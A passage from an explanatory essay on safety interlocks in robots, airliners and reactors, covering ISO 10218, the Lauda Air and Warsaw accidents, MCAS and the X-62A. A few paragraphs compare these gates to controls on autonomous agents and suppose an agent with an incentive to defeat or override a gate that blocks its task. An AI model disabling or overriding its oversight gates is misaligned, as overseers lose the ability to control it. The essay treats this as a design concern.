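The answers lead through a branching diagram, the *risk graph*, to a required *performance level* from a, the lowest, to e, the highest.

| Exposure | Avoiding the harm | Level if the injury is reversible | Level if it is irreversible or fatal |
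|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom or brief | Possible | a | c |
| Seldom or brief | Scarcely possible | b | d |
| Frequent or long | Possible | b | d |
| Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | c | e |

For example, a worker places parts in front of a robot several hundred times a shift, and a light curtain stops the arm whenever the worker reaches in. Without the curtain, the arm could crush the worker's hand against the workbench, which would normally cause permanent damage. The arm moves slowly enough at that point for an alert person to pull back. The branch for permanent injury, frequent exposure and avoidable harm ends at level d.

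Level d requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the gate unable to stop the arm, which would cause a missed refusal the next time a stop is needed. The upper limit is one such failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running for a single robot. At that rate, 1,000 robots running day and night would have about nine such failures a year. Most would injure nobody, since an injury also requires someone to be in the arm's way before the fault is found.

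If the arm could only bruise the hand and the other two answers stayed the same, the required level would be b, which allows almost 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, ten times as many. In every row of the table, changing the injury from reversible to irreversible raises the requirement by two levels.

The question about recovery is much coarser than the undo costs that Gavšin calculated. A lost fingertip and a death receive the same rating because both are irreversible. Designers also answer the question once for each hazard and its gate, rather than before each movement. However, it covers injuries, which Gavšin's sensors could miss.

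### The end of a single reliability level

Until 2025, robot designers rarely needed the risk graph, because the 2011 edition set level d for a robot's safety functions in general. This normally meant two channels of electronics, so that a single fault couldn't disable the gate. Designers could depart from these requirements only if a comprehensive risk assessment justified it.

The new edition sets a default level for each function, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes. Designers can accept the default or justify another level with a more demanding risk assessment.

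| Function | Default level | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | c | Stop all dangerous functions |
| Protective stop | d | Stop the dangerous functions that the safeguard covers |
| Enabling switch | d | Trigger a protective stop |
| Reduced speed | d | Keep the robot at or below its set limit, at most 250 mm/s |

The emergency stop has the lowest level of the four because designers can't rely on it as the main protection. It works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button in time. A light curtain has to work every time someone reaches in, often when that person isn't paying attention to the robot.

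Part 1 also now requires more than 20 named safety functions, where it used to require "just a few", Nelson Shea (2025) wrote in *Warning! Explicit Content*. She led the international group that revised the standard and works for the robot manufacturer Universal Robots. She thinks most of the new text states what careful readers had already inferred from the 2011 edition, but that every manufacturer has gaps to close. The clarifications made the standard longer. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223.

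Manufacturers can now also reach level d with a design that lacks two full channels, if its calculated rate of dangerous failures is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, less than half the usual upper limit for the level. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, note that this permits a single channel with automatic tests. KEBA's product manager wondered whether single-channel safety would now spread in robotics. Two channels keep the gate working after any one fault, including one that nobody predicted, whereas a calculated rate is only as reliable as the component data behind it. But two identical channels can both fail from a common cause.

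### A separate class for weak robots

The other main change sorts robots by physical reach in the broad sense, including force and speed. A robot belongs to Class I only if it meets all three of these limits:

- its moving parts have a mass of 10 kg or less
- its tool can't move faster than 250 mm/s
- it can't exert a force of more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object

Every other robot is in Class II. The class depends on the most the machine could do without its safety functions, so a powerful arm that software limits to 250 mm/s is still in Class II. If the arm is mounted on a mobile base, the mass of the base counts too, which puts most mobile robots in Class II.

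Safety functions in Class I need only level b, because even a failure would do little damage. Ferraro and colleagues, of Italy's national institute for insurance against accidents at work, trace the force limit to research at the University of Mainz on when pressure begins to hurt. In that research, a force of 50 newtons was below the onset of pain for every part of the body. The prescribed test applies this force to an area of at least half a square centimetre, so the pressure is at most 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is also below the onset of pain.

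The class describes the robot without its tool. If a tool applies the same 50 newtons through a point of one square millimetre, the pressure is 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, fifty times the tested value. Taczała (2025), who manages industrial robot products at Mitsubishi Electric, also warns in *Changes to ISO 10218* that a Class I robot can be dangerous in poor working conditions. He expects the class to suit laboratories, electronics assembly and teaching, but to be too weak and slow for much of car-making, metalworking and furniture production.

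A low level in the robot can also limit the whole installation. Suppose a safe stop requires both the arm and its gripper to stop, and the arm's stop has level b and the gripper's has level c. The complete stop then reaches level b at most under the standard method for combining levels when the exact failure rates are unknown. An installer who needs level d must get a better robot stop or add protection that doesn't rely on that stop. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that the new class moves some of the work from the robot's manufacturer to the installer.

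### Trading speed for floor space

Some robots share their space with people without a fence. The 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a complete application can be collaborative. Of the methods it describes, *speed and separation monitoring* most clearly shows the trade-off between safety and performance. Sensors track the distance between the robot and any person, and the robot must be able to stop before they make contact.

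ISO published a formula for this in 2016, in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, most of which it has since moved into Part 2. The minimum distance S is the sum of six terms:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z₁ + Z₂

In this example, a person and a robot move straight towards each other, with the person walking at 1.6 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes steadily at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 0.1 seconds from 0.5 metres per second and 0.4 seconds from 2 metres per second. The last three terms are also round figures chosen for illustration.

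| Term | Meaning | Robot at 0.5 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sₕ | How far the person walks during the reaction and the braking | 0.32 m | 0.80 m |
| Sᵣ | How far the robot moves before it begins to brake | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| Sₛ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.03 m | 0.40 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
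| Z₁ | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Z₂ | Error in the position of the robot | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| S | Minimum distance | 1.40 m | 2.40 m |

The faster robot needs an extra metre in every direction. This widens the circle around it from a radius of 1.4 metres to 2.4 and increases the area from about 6 square metres to about 18, so a robot moving four times as fast needs three times as much floor. Nearly half of the extra metre is needed because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes.

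A controller can use both distances, letting the robot work at 2 metres per second while everyone is at least 2.4 metres away, slowing it to 0.5 metres per second as someone approaches, and stopping it if they come within 1.4 metres. Each slowdown is a partial refusal, and in a busy aisle a robot might spend much of the day at the lower speed. The calculation assumes that people move at no more than 1.6 metres per second, so the distances may be too short for someone who is running.

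Slowing the robot further gains little, because the sensor's limits and the reaction time mean that even a robot that has almost stopped would need 1.16 metres in this example. The method therefore can't support tasks in which a person and a moving robot touch the same object. For those, the standard offers *power and force limiting*, which allows contact but keeps it below set limits. IBF Solutions explains that the limits differ between a hand that the robot traps and an arm that it pushes aside, since a person whose arm is pushed can move away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

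### Why workers defeat guards

A gate that meets its performance level still protects nobody if someone has disabled it. Engineers call this *defeating* a safeguard. Unlike a bypass, it is done without authorisation, a record or an end date.

Workers commonly defeat the protective devices on machines. In 2006, HVBG, then the association of German industrial accident insurers, reported a survey on metalworking machines which indicated that workers had defeated about 37% of protective devices, permanently or from time to time. The figure comes from questionnaires, not inspections, and is now twenty years old, so it is a better guide to the scale of the problem than to the present rate.

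The motives were mostly practical. Workers wanted to work faster or more comfortably, to see the process, or to avoid repeated interruptions. The problem was worst in tasks such as setting up a machine or finding a fault. From the worker's point of view, the guard's block in these cases is a false refusal, because the job requires the task and the designer has provided no other way to do it.

Disabling a protective stop can matter more than how reliably it was engineered. A stop at performance level d fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, but if a worker disables it for one hour in every 40-hour week, it is missing for 25,000 of those hours. Raising the requirement from level d to level e would not change that figure, and if the stricter design stopped the machine more often, workers could end up disabling it more.

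ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, therefore has designers first look for incentives to defeat the interlock. They consider whether each task, in each mode, would be easier, faster or more precise without the guard. If so, they change the machine to remove that advantage, for example by adding a mode for the task or a window in the guard. They make the interlock harder to defeat only if some incentive remains.

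Several features of ISO 10218 fit this approach. The manual modes let a programmer legitimately move the robot with the gate open, under a speed limit and while holding the enabling switch. The new edition also requires a *normal stop*, which stops the robot without dropping its load, for routine use such as at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions reports that one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Without a normal stop, workers tend to use the emergency button for routine stops, and others can then no longer assume that pressing it means something is wrong.

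DGUV also describes what happens when technicians unplug a teach pendant to use it on another robot. This disconnects the pendant's emergency stop, which halts the whole production line unless designers have provided for it. They can build in a temporary bypass that lasts a few minutes, long enough to fit a replacement plug. Because the bypass is timed, the protection returns even if the technician forgets about it.

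An autonomous agent could have a similar incentive to defeat a gate if the gate regularly prevents it from finishing its task and it can change the gate's settings. A key switch or a separate safety controller prevents the agent from changing those settings. Designing the gate so that it seldom blocks legitimate work also reduces the pressure on the agent's supervisors to turn the gate off.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

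ISO 10218 doesn't apply to robots in homes, hospitals or places open to the public. When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, the standard also doesn't cover the hazards of the platform's movement. European law covers much more. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that changes to the timetable of the EU's separate law on artificial intelligence have not moved that date.

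Standards make it easier to show compliance. In September 2026, the European Commission listed the new ISO 10218 under the old directive, so robots built to the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Humanoid robots have fewer published standards. According to Le Fil Robotique, a guide examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found that ISO had published none of them.

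The regulation adds rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Manufacturers must design them to meet three requirements:

- The system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
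- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The first requirement combines permission for a defined task with a limit on where the robot can move. Engineers can enforce a movement space with the axis limits and monitored boundaries that factory robots already have. Restricting a robot to its task is harder, because a safety controller can detect that an arm has crossed a line but not that it is sorting the wrong objects. More general robots will need more broadly defined tasks, so this part of the rule will exclude less.

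The records are meant to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They help explain a failure afterwards but don't prevent one. A separate rule for control systems in general requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, and this log must remain available for five years after each upload.

Under another general rule, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot may learn a better route between two shelves but must not learn to ignore the boundary between them.

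The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term presumably covers a robot that updates its own model during use, but it's less clear whether it covers one whose model no longer changes after training. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour when they perform safety functions. If a foundation model chooses the movements and a conventional controller enforces the speed and space limits, the model doesn't appear to perform a safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep learning systems out of the gate, as robot makers already do.

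The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle in a warehouse or on a farm, either to work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices or to carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles. Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and warns them of any present or approaching danger that needs their intervention.

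Through the supervisory function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These actions are available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. Nobody has to approve each movement the way a programmer does with an enabling switch, but the machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The machine therefore has to stop if the connection is lost, and its designer must make sure that it can stop safely wherever it is.

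## Airliners and the gates on reverse thrust, spoilers and automatic trim

A warehouse robot can stop when it loses contact with its supervisor, but an airliner in flight has to keep flying, so any gate on its controls must leave the pilots able to fly it. The danger of using reverse thrust and ground spoilers also changes at touchdown. Both help to stop an aircraft on the runway, but either can destroy it in the air.

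### How an aircraft tells air from ground

A thrust reverser slows an aircraft by directing part of an engine's airflow forwards. The first jet airliners had no reversers. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Boeing 767-300ER*, manufacturers added them because early engines produced quite a lot of thrust even at idle and early anti-skid brakes were weak. Reversers help most on wet or icy runways.

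Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing after landing. At touchdown the wings still produce lift, so the wheels carry only part of the aircraft's weight and the brakes have little grip. Airbus' safety magazine *Safety First* (2010) explains that the spoilers reduce the lift and so transfer the weight to the landing gear.

A few feet above the runway, the same loss of lift drops the aircraft. Airbus describes a sequence in which the pilots leave the thrust on during the landing, the aircraft bounces, and they pull the thrust levers back while it is in the air. If less than three seconds have passed since the first touchdown, the spoilers extend and the aircraft falls from a height of 5 to 15 feet. Airbus found that spoilers extending during a bounce were the root cause of 15–20% of hard landings.

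No sensor measures "on the ground" directly, so the aircraft's computers infer it from other signals.

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compression of the landing gear | Weight on each main leg | After a fast, gentle touchdown, the wings still carry most of the weight |
| Wheel speed | Rotation of the tyres against the runway | On standing water, the wheels may slide without turning |
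| Radio altitude | Height, from radio waves that the ground reflects | An error of a few feet can hide the difference between rolling and floating |

Designers usually combine the signals. Busterpilot, chrislamb and shortfuel (2010), discussing the Airbus A320's manual on a pilots' forum, mention one condition that requires both a radio altitude below 6 feet and compressed landing gear on both sides.

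An error in inferring whether the aircraft is on the ground can disable controls unrelated to braking. FlightGlobal reports that a shallow bounce during an A320 training flight left one channel of a computer calculating elevator commands for flight and the other calculating them for the ground. The elevators, which raise and lower the nose, locked in the neutral position, so the nose did not rise when the aircraft accelerated for its next take-off. All seven people on board survived the accident.

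### Lauda Air 004

On 26 May 1991, a Boeing 767 of the Austrian airline Lauda Air was climbing away from Bangkok when the thrust reverser on its left engine deployed. The aircraft broke up and all 223 people on board died.

Two hydraulic valves in series acted as locks on the reverser:

- The *isolation valve* let hydraulic pressure into the reverser system. In flight, switches that sensed whether the aircraft was in the air normally kept it closed.
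- The *directional valve* sent that pressure to open the reverser or to close it. A spring held the valve in the closing position, and it needed an electrical signal to move.

A mechanical interlock in the cockpit also prevented the pilots from raising the reverse levers unless the forward thrust levers were at idle.

Boeing had added a further protection, called *auto-restow*, which weakened the first lock. On earlier 747s, badly adjusted reversers had sometimes crept backwards in flight until the airflow pulled them open. To prevent this, the 767's auto-restow system detected slight movement and briefly opened the isolation valve so that hydraulic pressure could push the reverser shut. The *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report*, by Thailand's Airplane Accident Investigation Committee, notes that auto-restow opened the valve whether or not the aircraft was in the air. While the system was operating,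 only the directional valve kept the reverser closed. Inspections after the accident found that about 40% of the reversers checked had auto-restow sensors out of adjustment, which could trigger the system needlessly.

Nearly six minutes after take-off, the Lauda pilots noticed an intermittent reverser warning. The investigators thought auto-restow might have been cycling. The pilots' handbook stated that additional failures might cause the reverser to deploy in flight, but it prescribed no action, and they flew on. About nine minutes later the co-pilot exclaimed that the reverser had deployed, and the voice recording ended 29 seconds after that.

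The investigators found that the left reverser had opened while the engine was at climb power. A computer then cut the thrust, as designed, but an engine takes about six to eight seconds to slow to idle. In Boeing's simulation, the reversed airflow removed about a quarter of the lift, and the company's chief 767 test pilot could recover only if he applied full opposite controls within four to six seconds. The automatic thrust cut was therefore too slow to save a crew that reacted late.

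Investigators could not establish why the directional valve had moved, and they found no specific fault. Tests showed that a short circuit during an auto-restow could move it for up to a second, and that dirt inside the valve could have a similar effect. But fire had melted the flight data recorder's tape, and the valve was returned only nine months later, in exchange for a reward, after strangers had taken it apart and reassembled it.

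The FAA adds that the wires for the two locks ran through the same bundles in the fuselage. Although the locks worked independently, one damaged bundle might have supplied current to both. Such a common-cause failure is a possible explanation, but it has not been established.

The regulators had also misjudged how dangerous it was to reverse thrust in flight. Before 1991, crews had reported more than 100 in-flight reversals on several types of aircraft, with no serious loss of control. Boeing and the FAA tested the 767 at low speed with the engine at idle, because they believed the controls would be more effective at higher speeds. On older aircraft the engines sat well below or behind the front of the wing. The 767's were almost directly in front of it, so at high speed and power the reversed air flowed over the wing and destroyed its lift. The earlier reversals had mostly happened on aircraft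 with engines placed differently, though the 767 itself had also had two partial deployments without a problem.

In August 1991 the FAA ordered airlines to deactivate the reversers on all 767s, so that no command could deploy them. Boeing then separated the systems for opening and closing the reverser, added another valve, and isolated and shielded the critical wiring. In 1994 the FAA began to require a third lock, the *sync lock*. A task force had concluded that the 707, the 727 and the earliest 737s were the only Boeing airliners that pilots could control after a reverser deployed in flight, so all the others had to have the third lock.

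### The "extremely improbable" standard

The FAA concluded that, on aircraft like the 767, a thrust reversal in flight should be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen even once in the life of the whole fleet. This is what "extremely improbable", the aircraft certification standard for catastrophic failures, ordinarily means. Engineers usually take it to mean a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

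By comparison, performance level d for factory robots allows just under 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of catastrophic failures of one kind is 0.09, so there would probably be none. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would be 90. The comparison is rough because most failures of a robot's gate injure nobody.

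Nobody can confirm a rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing, because even this fleet would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, so the result depends on whether the parts fail independently.

Suppose each of two locks has a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing open in a given flight hour. If they fail independently, the probability that both do is 10⁻¹⁰, which easily meets the standard. But if their wires share a bundle, and the probability that damage to it opens both locks is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, then both locks opening is a hundred times more likely than the standard allows. Adding a third lock with its wires in the same bundle would barely help. A third lock of the same quality with separate wiring would reduce the probability of all three opening to about 10⁻¹².

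### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 from Frankfurt landed in Warsaw in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airport. Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind. The right main wheels touched the runway nine seconds before the left ones registered contact.

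The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out what each braking device required:

| Device | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | The pilots have selected them, and either both main legs are compressed, with a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots |
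| Thrust reversers | The pilots have selected them, and both main legs are compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both sides are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

With its weight on one side, the aircraft met none of these conditions. The pilot tried the brakes, found they did not work, and asked his colleague to help.

| Time after the right wheels touched | Event | Distance along the runway | Speed over the ground |
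|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Right wheels touch down | 770 m | 170 knots |
| 4 s | Reverse levers reach full | 1,113 m | 164 knots |
| 9 s | Left leg registers as compressed | 1,525 m | 154 knots |
| 11 s | Spoilers are fully extended | 1,680 m | 148 knots |
| 12 s | Reversers start to move | 1,756 m | 144 knots |
| 14 s | Reverse thrust reaches its maximum | 1,900 m | 132 knots |
| 31 s | Aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 72 knots |

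Höhl and Ladkin (1997) note that the wheel brakes began to work only after about 13 seconds. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died, and the other 68 people escaped.

The gate on the spoilers was partly circular. Spoilers put weight on the wheels, but they could not extend until the wheels carried enough weight or were turning fast enough. Both conditions required a signal from both sides of the aircraft, so one raised wing could prevent either from being met. Because of the extra speed, the wings kept producing lift, and the left landing gear leg did not compress until the aircraft had slowed down.

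Radio altitude alone would not have been a sufficient substitute. The recorded altitude was zero when the right wheels touched, nine seconds before the left leg registered touchdown. But it varied by up to two feet in either direction while the aircraft was rolling, so a gate that relied only on it could extend the spoilers just above the runway.

The commission blamed the accident mainly on the crew's decisions. The tailwind was about 18 knots at touchdown, against a limit of 10, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also said that the design of the braking systems affected the crew's actions. Höhl and Ladkin object that the report's conclusions omit fundamental causes that appear in its body.

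A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. The aircraft decelerated at an average of about 1.92 m/s² between the moment the left leg registered and the end of the runway. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have stopped about 40 metres before the end, though standing water could easily have eliminated that small margin. With a normal speed and an acceptable tailwind, the same gate would probably not have caused an accident.

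The two accidents involved opposite errors:

| | Lauda Air 004 | Lufthansa 2904 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Climbing at about 25,000 feet | Rolling on the right main wheels |
| What happened | A reverser opened | The spoilers and reversers stayed closed for nine seconds |
| Error | Missed refusal | False refusal |
| Reason | Auto-restow could open one lock, and the other failed for an unknown reason | The conditions required signals from both sides |
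| Later change | A third lock and separate wiring | Earlier detection of landing and partial spoilers |

### Loosening the gate on the spoilers

The Warsaw report found that pilots could not override the block on the spoilers and reversers even in an emergency, and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. Regulators later required other changes instead, which helped the aircraft register a landing sooner and allowed a weaker version of the blocked action on weaker evidence of a landing. Their orders address the same delay but don't mention the accident.

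The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320-111, -211, and -231 Airplanes* (1994) required two-stage shock absorbers so that the landing gear would signal ground contact earlier. One commenter objected that the new absorbers only made landings more comfortable. The FAA replied that earlier braking would help the aircraft stop within the distances in its manual.

France's civil aviation authority, the DGAC, then required a function called phased lift dumping, which allows the spoilers to extend partially when only one main landing gear leg is compressed. Its *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996) gave airlines a year to activate the function, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998) required the same change in the United States. The FAA estimated that the wiring change would take 17 hours and cost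 $1,020 per aircraft.

As Airbus described partial spoiler extension in 2010, the pilots must also have selected reverse on at least one engine, with the other thrust lever at or below idle. In Warsaw, the levers reached full reverse five seconds before the left leg registered as compressed. Under these rules, the spoilers could have started to rise then if the right leg was still compressed. Partial extension reduces lift, which helps compress the other leg and so meet the condition for full extension. It also does less harm than full extension if the aircraft is about to bounce.

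A false refusal could still occur when a pilot forgot to pull a thrust lever back to idle. A bulletin from the European regulator (EASA, 2008) reproduces a warning from the A320's procedures that the spoilers will not extend if a pilot leaves a lever above idle. The condition makes sense, since high thrust may mean that the crew wants to take off again, but Airbus traced some runway overruns to levers in the wrong position.

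In 2010 Airbus described new software that accepts more thrust lever positions. If the pilots have selected reverse on one engine, for example, the other lever no longer has to be at idle. The software also partially extends the spoilers at touchdown when both main landing gear legs register contact and the thrust levers are at or below their climb setting. This reduces the bounce that used to precede the worst hard landings. Airbus simulated about a dozen of these landings with and without the change, and the average load at the second impact fell from 3.2 to 1.7 times the force of gravity. The gate now blocks fewer needed actions and does less damage when it wrongly allows one.

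### MCAS and the limit on each activation

An authority limit can fail even if every command stays within it. This happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) contributed to two crashes. Lion Air 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

MCAS was software that lowered the aircraft's nose when the nose was pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally control the nose with the elevators, hinged panels on the back of that wing. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, the elevators may be unable to counteract it.

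According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, although the aircraft had two. FAA (2020), the regulator's review of the 737 MAX, describes what happened if that sensor gave a false high reading:

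1. MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down.
2. The pilot pressed a switch on the control column to tilt it back.
3. When the pilot released the switch, MCAS reset.
4. Five seconds later, if the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again by the same fixed amount, regardless of the stabiliser's position.

Suppose that MCAS moves the stabiliser by *m* degrees each time and the pilot reverses *p* degrees of it. After *n* cycles, the remaining error is:

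error = n × (m − p)

If *m* is 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses 2.0 degrees each time, the error grows by 0.5 degrees per cycle. It reaches 2.5 degrees after five cycles and 5 degrees, twice the supposed limit, after ten. If the pilot reverses only 0.5 degrees each time, the error reaches 4 degrees after two cycles. The original limit of 0.6 degrees would have given the pilots more time, but if they reversed 0.5 degrees of each movement, the error would still have reached 2.5 degrees after 25 cycles. On Lion Air 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

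When an agent can repeat an action, a limit on each command restricts the total only if something also limits the number of commands or the final position. If a controller may open a valve by at most 10% of its range per command, ten commands can open it completely. To prevent this, the gate has to track the valve's position or the earlier commands, because each command is within the limit.

In June 2016, after a test pilot had difficulty with repeated MCAS activations, a Boeing engineer wrote in an email that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but he did not think this was a safety issue. In another email, an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble.

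Boeing also relied on the pilots as the last gate. Its documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee reports that Boeing never told the FAA about this test.

Boeing had already built a more restricted version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. The redesigned 737 MAX has similar restrictions.

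| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | One at a time, without repetition | Repeated after each reset | One until the angle of attack returns to a low value |
| Angle-of-attack sensors | At least two | One | Two |
| Extent of movement | Small enough for pilots to counter easily | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, whatever the starting position | Stops while the elevators can still control the nose |

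The new limit is based on what the pilots need to keep control, so unlike a fixed number of degrees, it accounts for the stabiliser's position and the flying conditions. The FAA also required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Its review had found another very unlikely computer failure that would have needed a prompt response. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands.

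The aircraft switches MCAS off if its two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so reactor designers use voting among three or more. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. The same rule would be dangerous for spoilers on a short wet runway, where refusing to deploy them can cause an accident.

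### Hard limits and limits that pilots can override

Envelope protection limits the authority of the pilots' own commands. On an Airbus with electronic flight controls, the computers normally prevent the pilot from leaving the *envelope*, which is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. On an A320, they limit the bank to 67 degrees and the load to about 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard the pilot pulls the sidestick. These hard limits depend on working sensors and computers, and after certain failures the aircraft switches to simpler control rules with fewer protections.

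Boeing chose softer limits for the 777 and later the 787. As the aircraft approaches the edge of its flight envelope, the controls become harder to move, but the pilot can exceed the limit by applying more force.

Hard limits suit emergencies that leave no time for careful flying. With them, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull back fully and get nearly the best climb available, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to stalling or breaking. Investigators concluded that the Lauda 767 probably broke up because of shaking, excessive speed and the crew's large control movements as they tried to pull out of the dive. A limit on those movements might have kept the structure intact, though the pilots might still not have recovered.

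The case for an override is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Damaging a wing is better than hitting the ground, and a pilot may be aware of an imminent collision that the computers have not detected. The sensors can also be wrong. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people, because a flight control computer had reacted to false angle-of-attack data. A protection that can overrule the pilot needs better data than one that only warns, and the pilots need a quick way to disconnect it.

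Pilots can also use an override by mistake or at the wrong moment, as the co-pilot of the spacecraft SpaceShipTwo did in 2014 when he unlocked its tail too early. Neither Airbus nor Boeing has a clearly better safety record that can be attributed to this choice, because their aircraft differ in many other ways.

The case for an override is weaker for an autonomous agent than for a human pilot. A pilot can look out of the window and notice that an instrument is wrong, but an agent may rely on the same faulty sensor as the gate. If the agent can also override the gate, one bad reading may cause both to fail. The override would be more useful to a person with separate information.

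### A learned agent in a fighter

The X-62A shows how a learned agent can fly inside limits it doesn't control. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates this test aircraft, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its onboard simulation system passes experimental commands to the flight controls. Separate safety monitors can disengage that system when the aircraft exceeds set limits, and a safety pilot can disengage it at any time. Control then returns to the pilot and the F-16's normal flight controls.

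Agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards, first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023, one flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were on board the X-62A but did not have to switch the agent off during the dogfights. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. DARPA, the American military research agency, published the main results in April 2024.

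Keeping the limits separate makes such rapid changes practical. Engineers can replace the agent between flights without proving the safety of each new version from scratch, as long as the monitors and the pilot's disconnect switch stay the same. A certifier can inspect a limit on speed or load much more easily than they can inspect a neural network.

Although the dogfights were demanding for the agent, they were a weak test of the gate. If the safety pilots never had to intervene, the flights don't show whether the limits would have stopped a serious mistake in time. Twenty-one flights are also far too few to show a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. The arrangement's safe state is a trained pilot ready to take over a fast-moving aircraft within seconds, which an uncrewed machine does not have.

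## Nuclear reactors and the conditions for moving control rods

Reactor operators can stop a nuclear chain reaction at any time by inserting the control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Lowering the rods into the core, which holds the fuel, reduces the reactor's power, and withdrawing them raises it. Designers restrict withdrawal more than insertion. An operator can drop every rod into the core with one switch, without permission and whatever the state of the plant. Interlocks limit when rods can be withdrawn, and the reactor shuts down automatically if its power rises too far.

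The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, describes this scheme for a pressurised-water reactor. In this type of reactor, pressurised water carries heat from the core to steam generators, whose steam drives a turbine. The manual dates from around 2000 and each plant sets its own limits, so its figures are only typical.

### How the rods fall

The rods hang from electrically powered drive mechanisms above the core. An automatic shutdown, or *trip*, works by cutting that power:

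1. Sensors detect that a measurement, such as pressure, has passed its limit.
2. The protection system stops the current in a small coil inside a circuit breaker.
3. Without current, the coil releases a latch, and a spring opens the breaker.
4. The drive mechanisms lose power, and all the rods fall into the core under their own weight.

Two breakers in series supply the power, so opening either one drops the rods. Each breaker has its own *train*, an independent copy of the protection logic. A breaker stays closed only while its coil has current, so a broken wire or dead battery in the coil's circuit opens it, just as a trip signal would. The most likely failure, a loss of power, therefore causes a false refusal.

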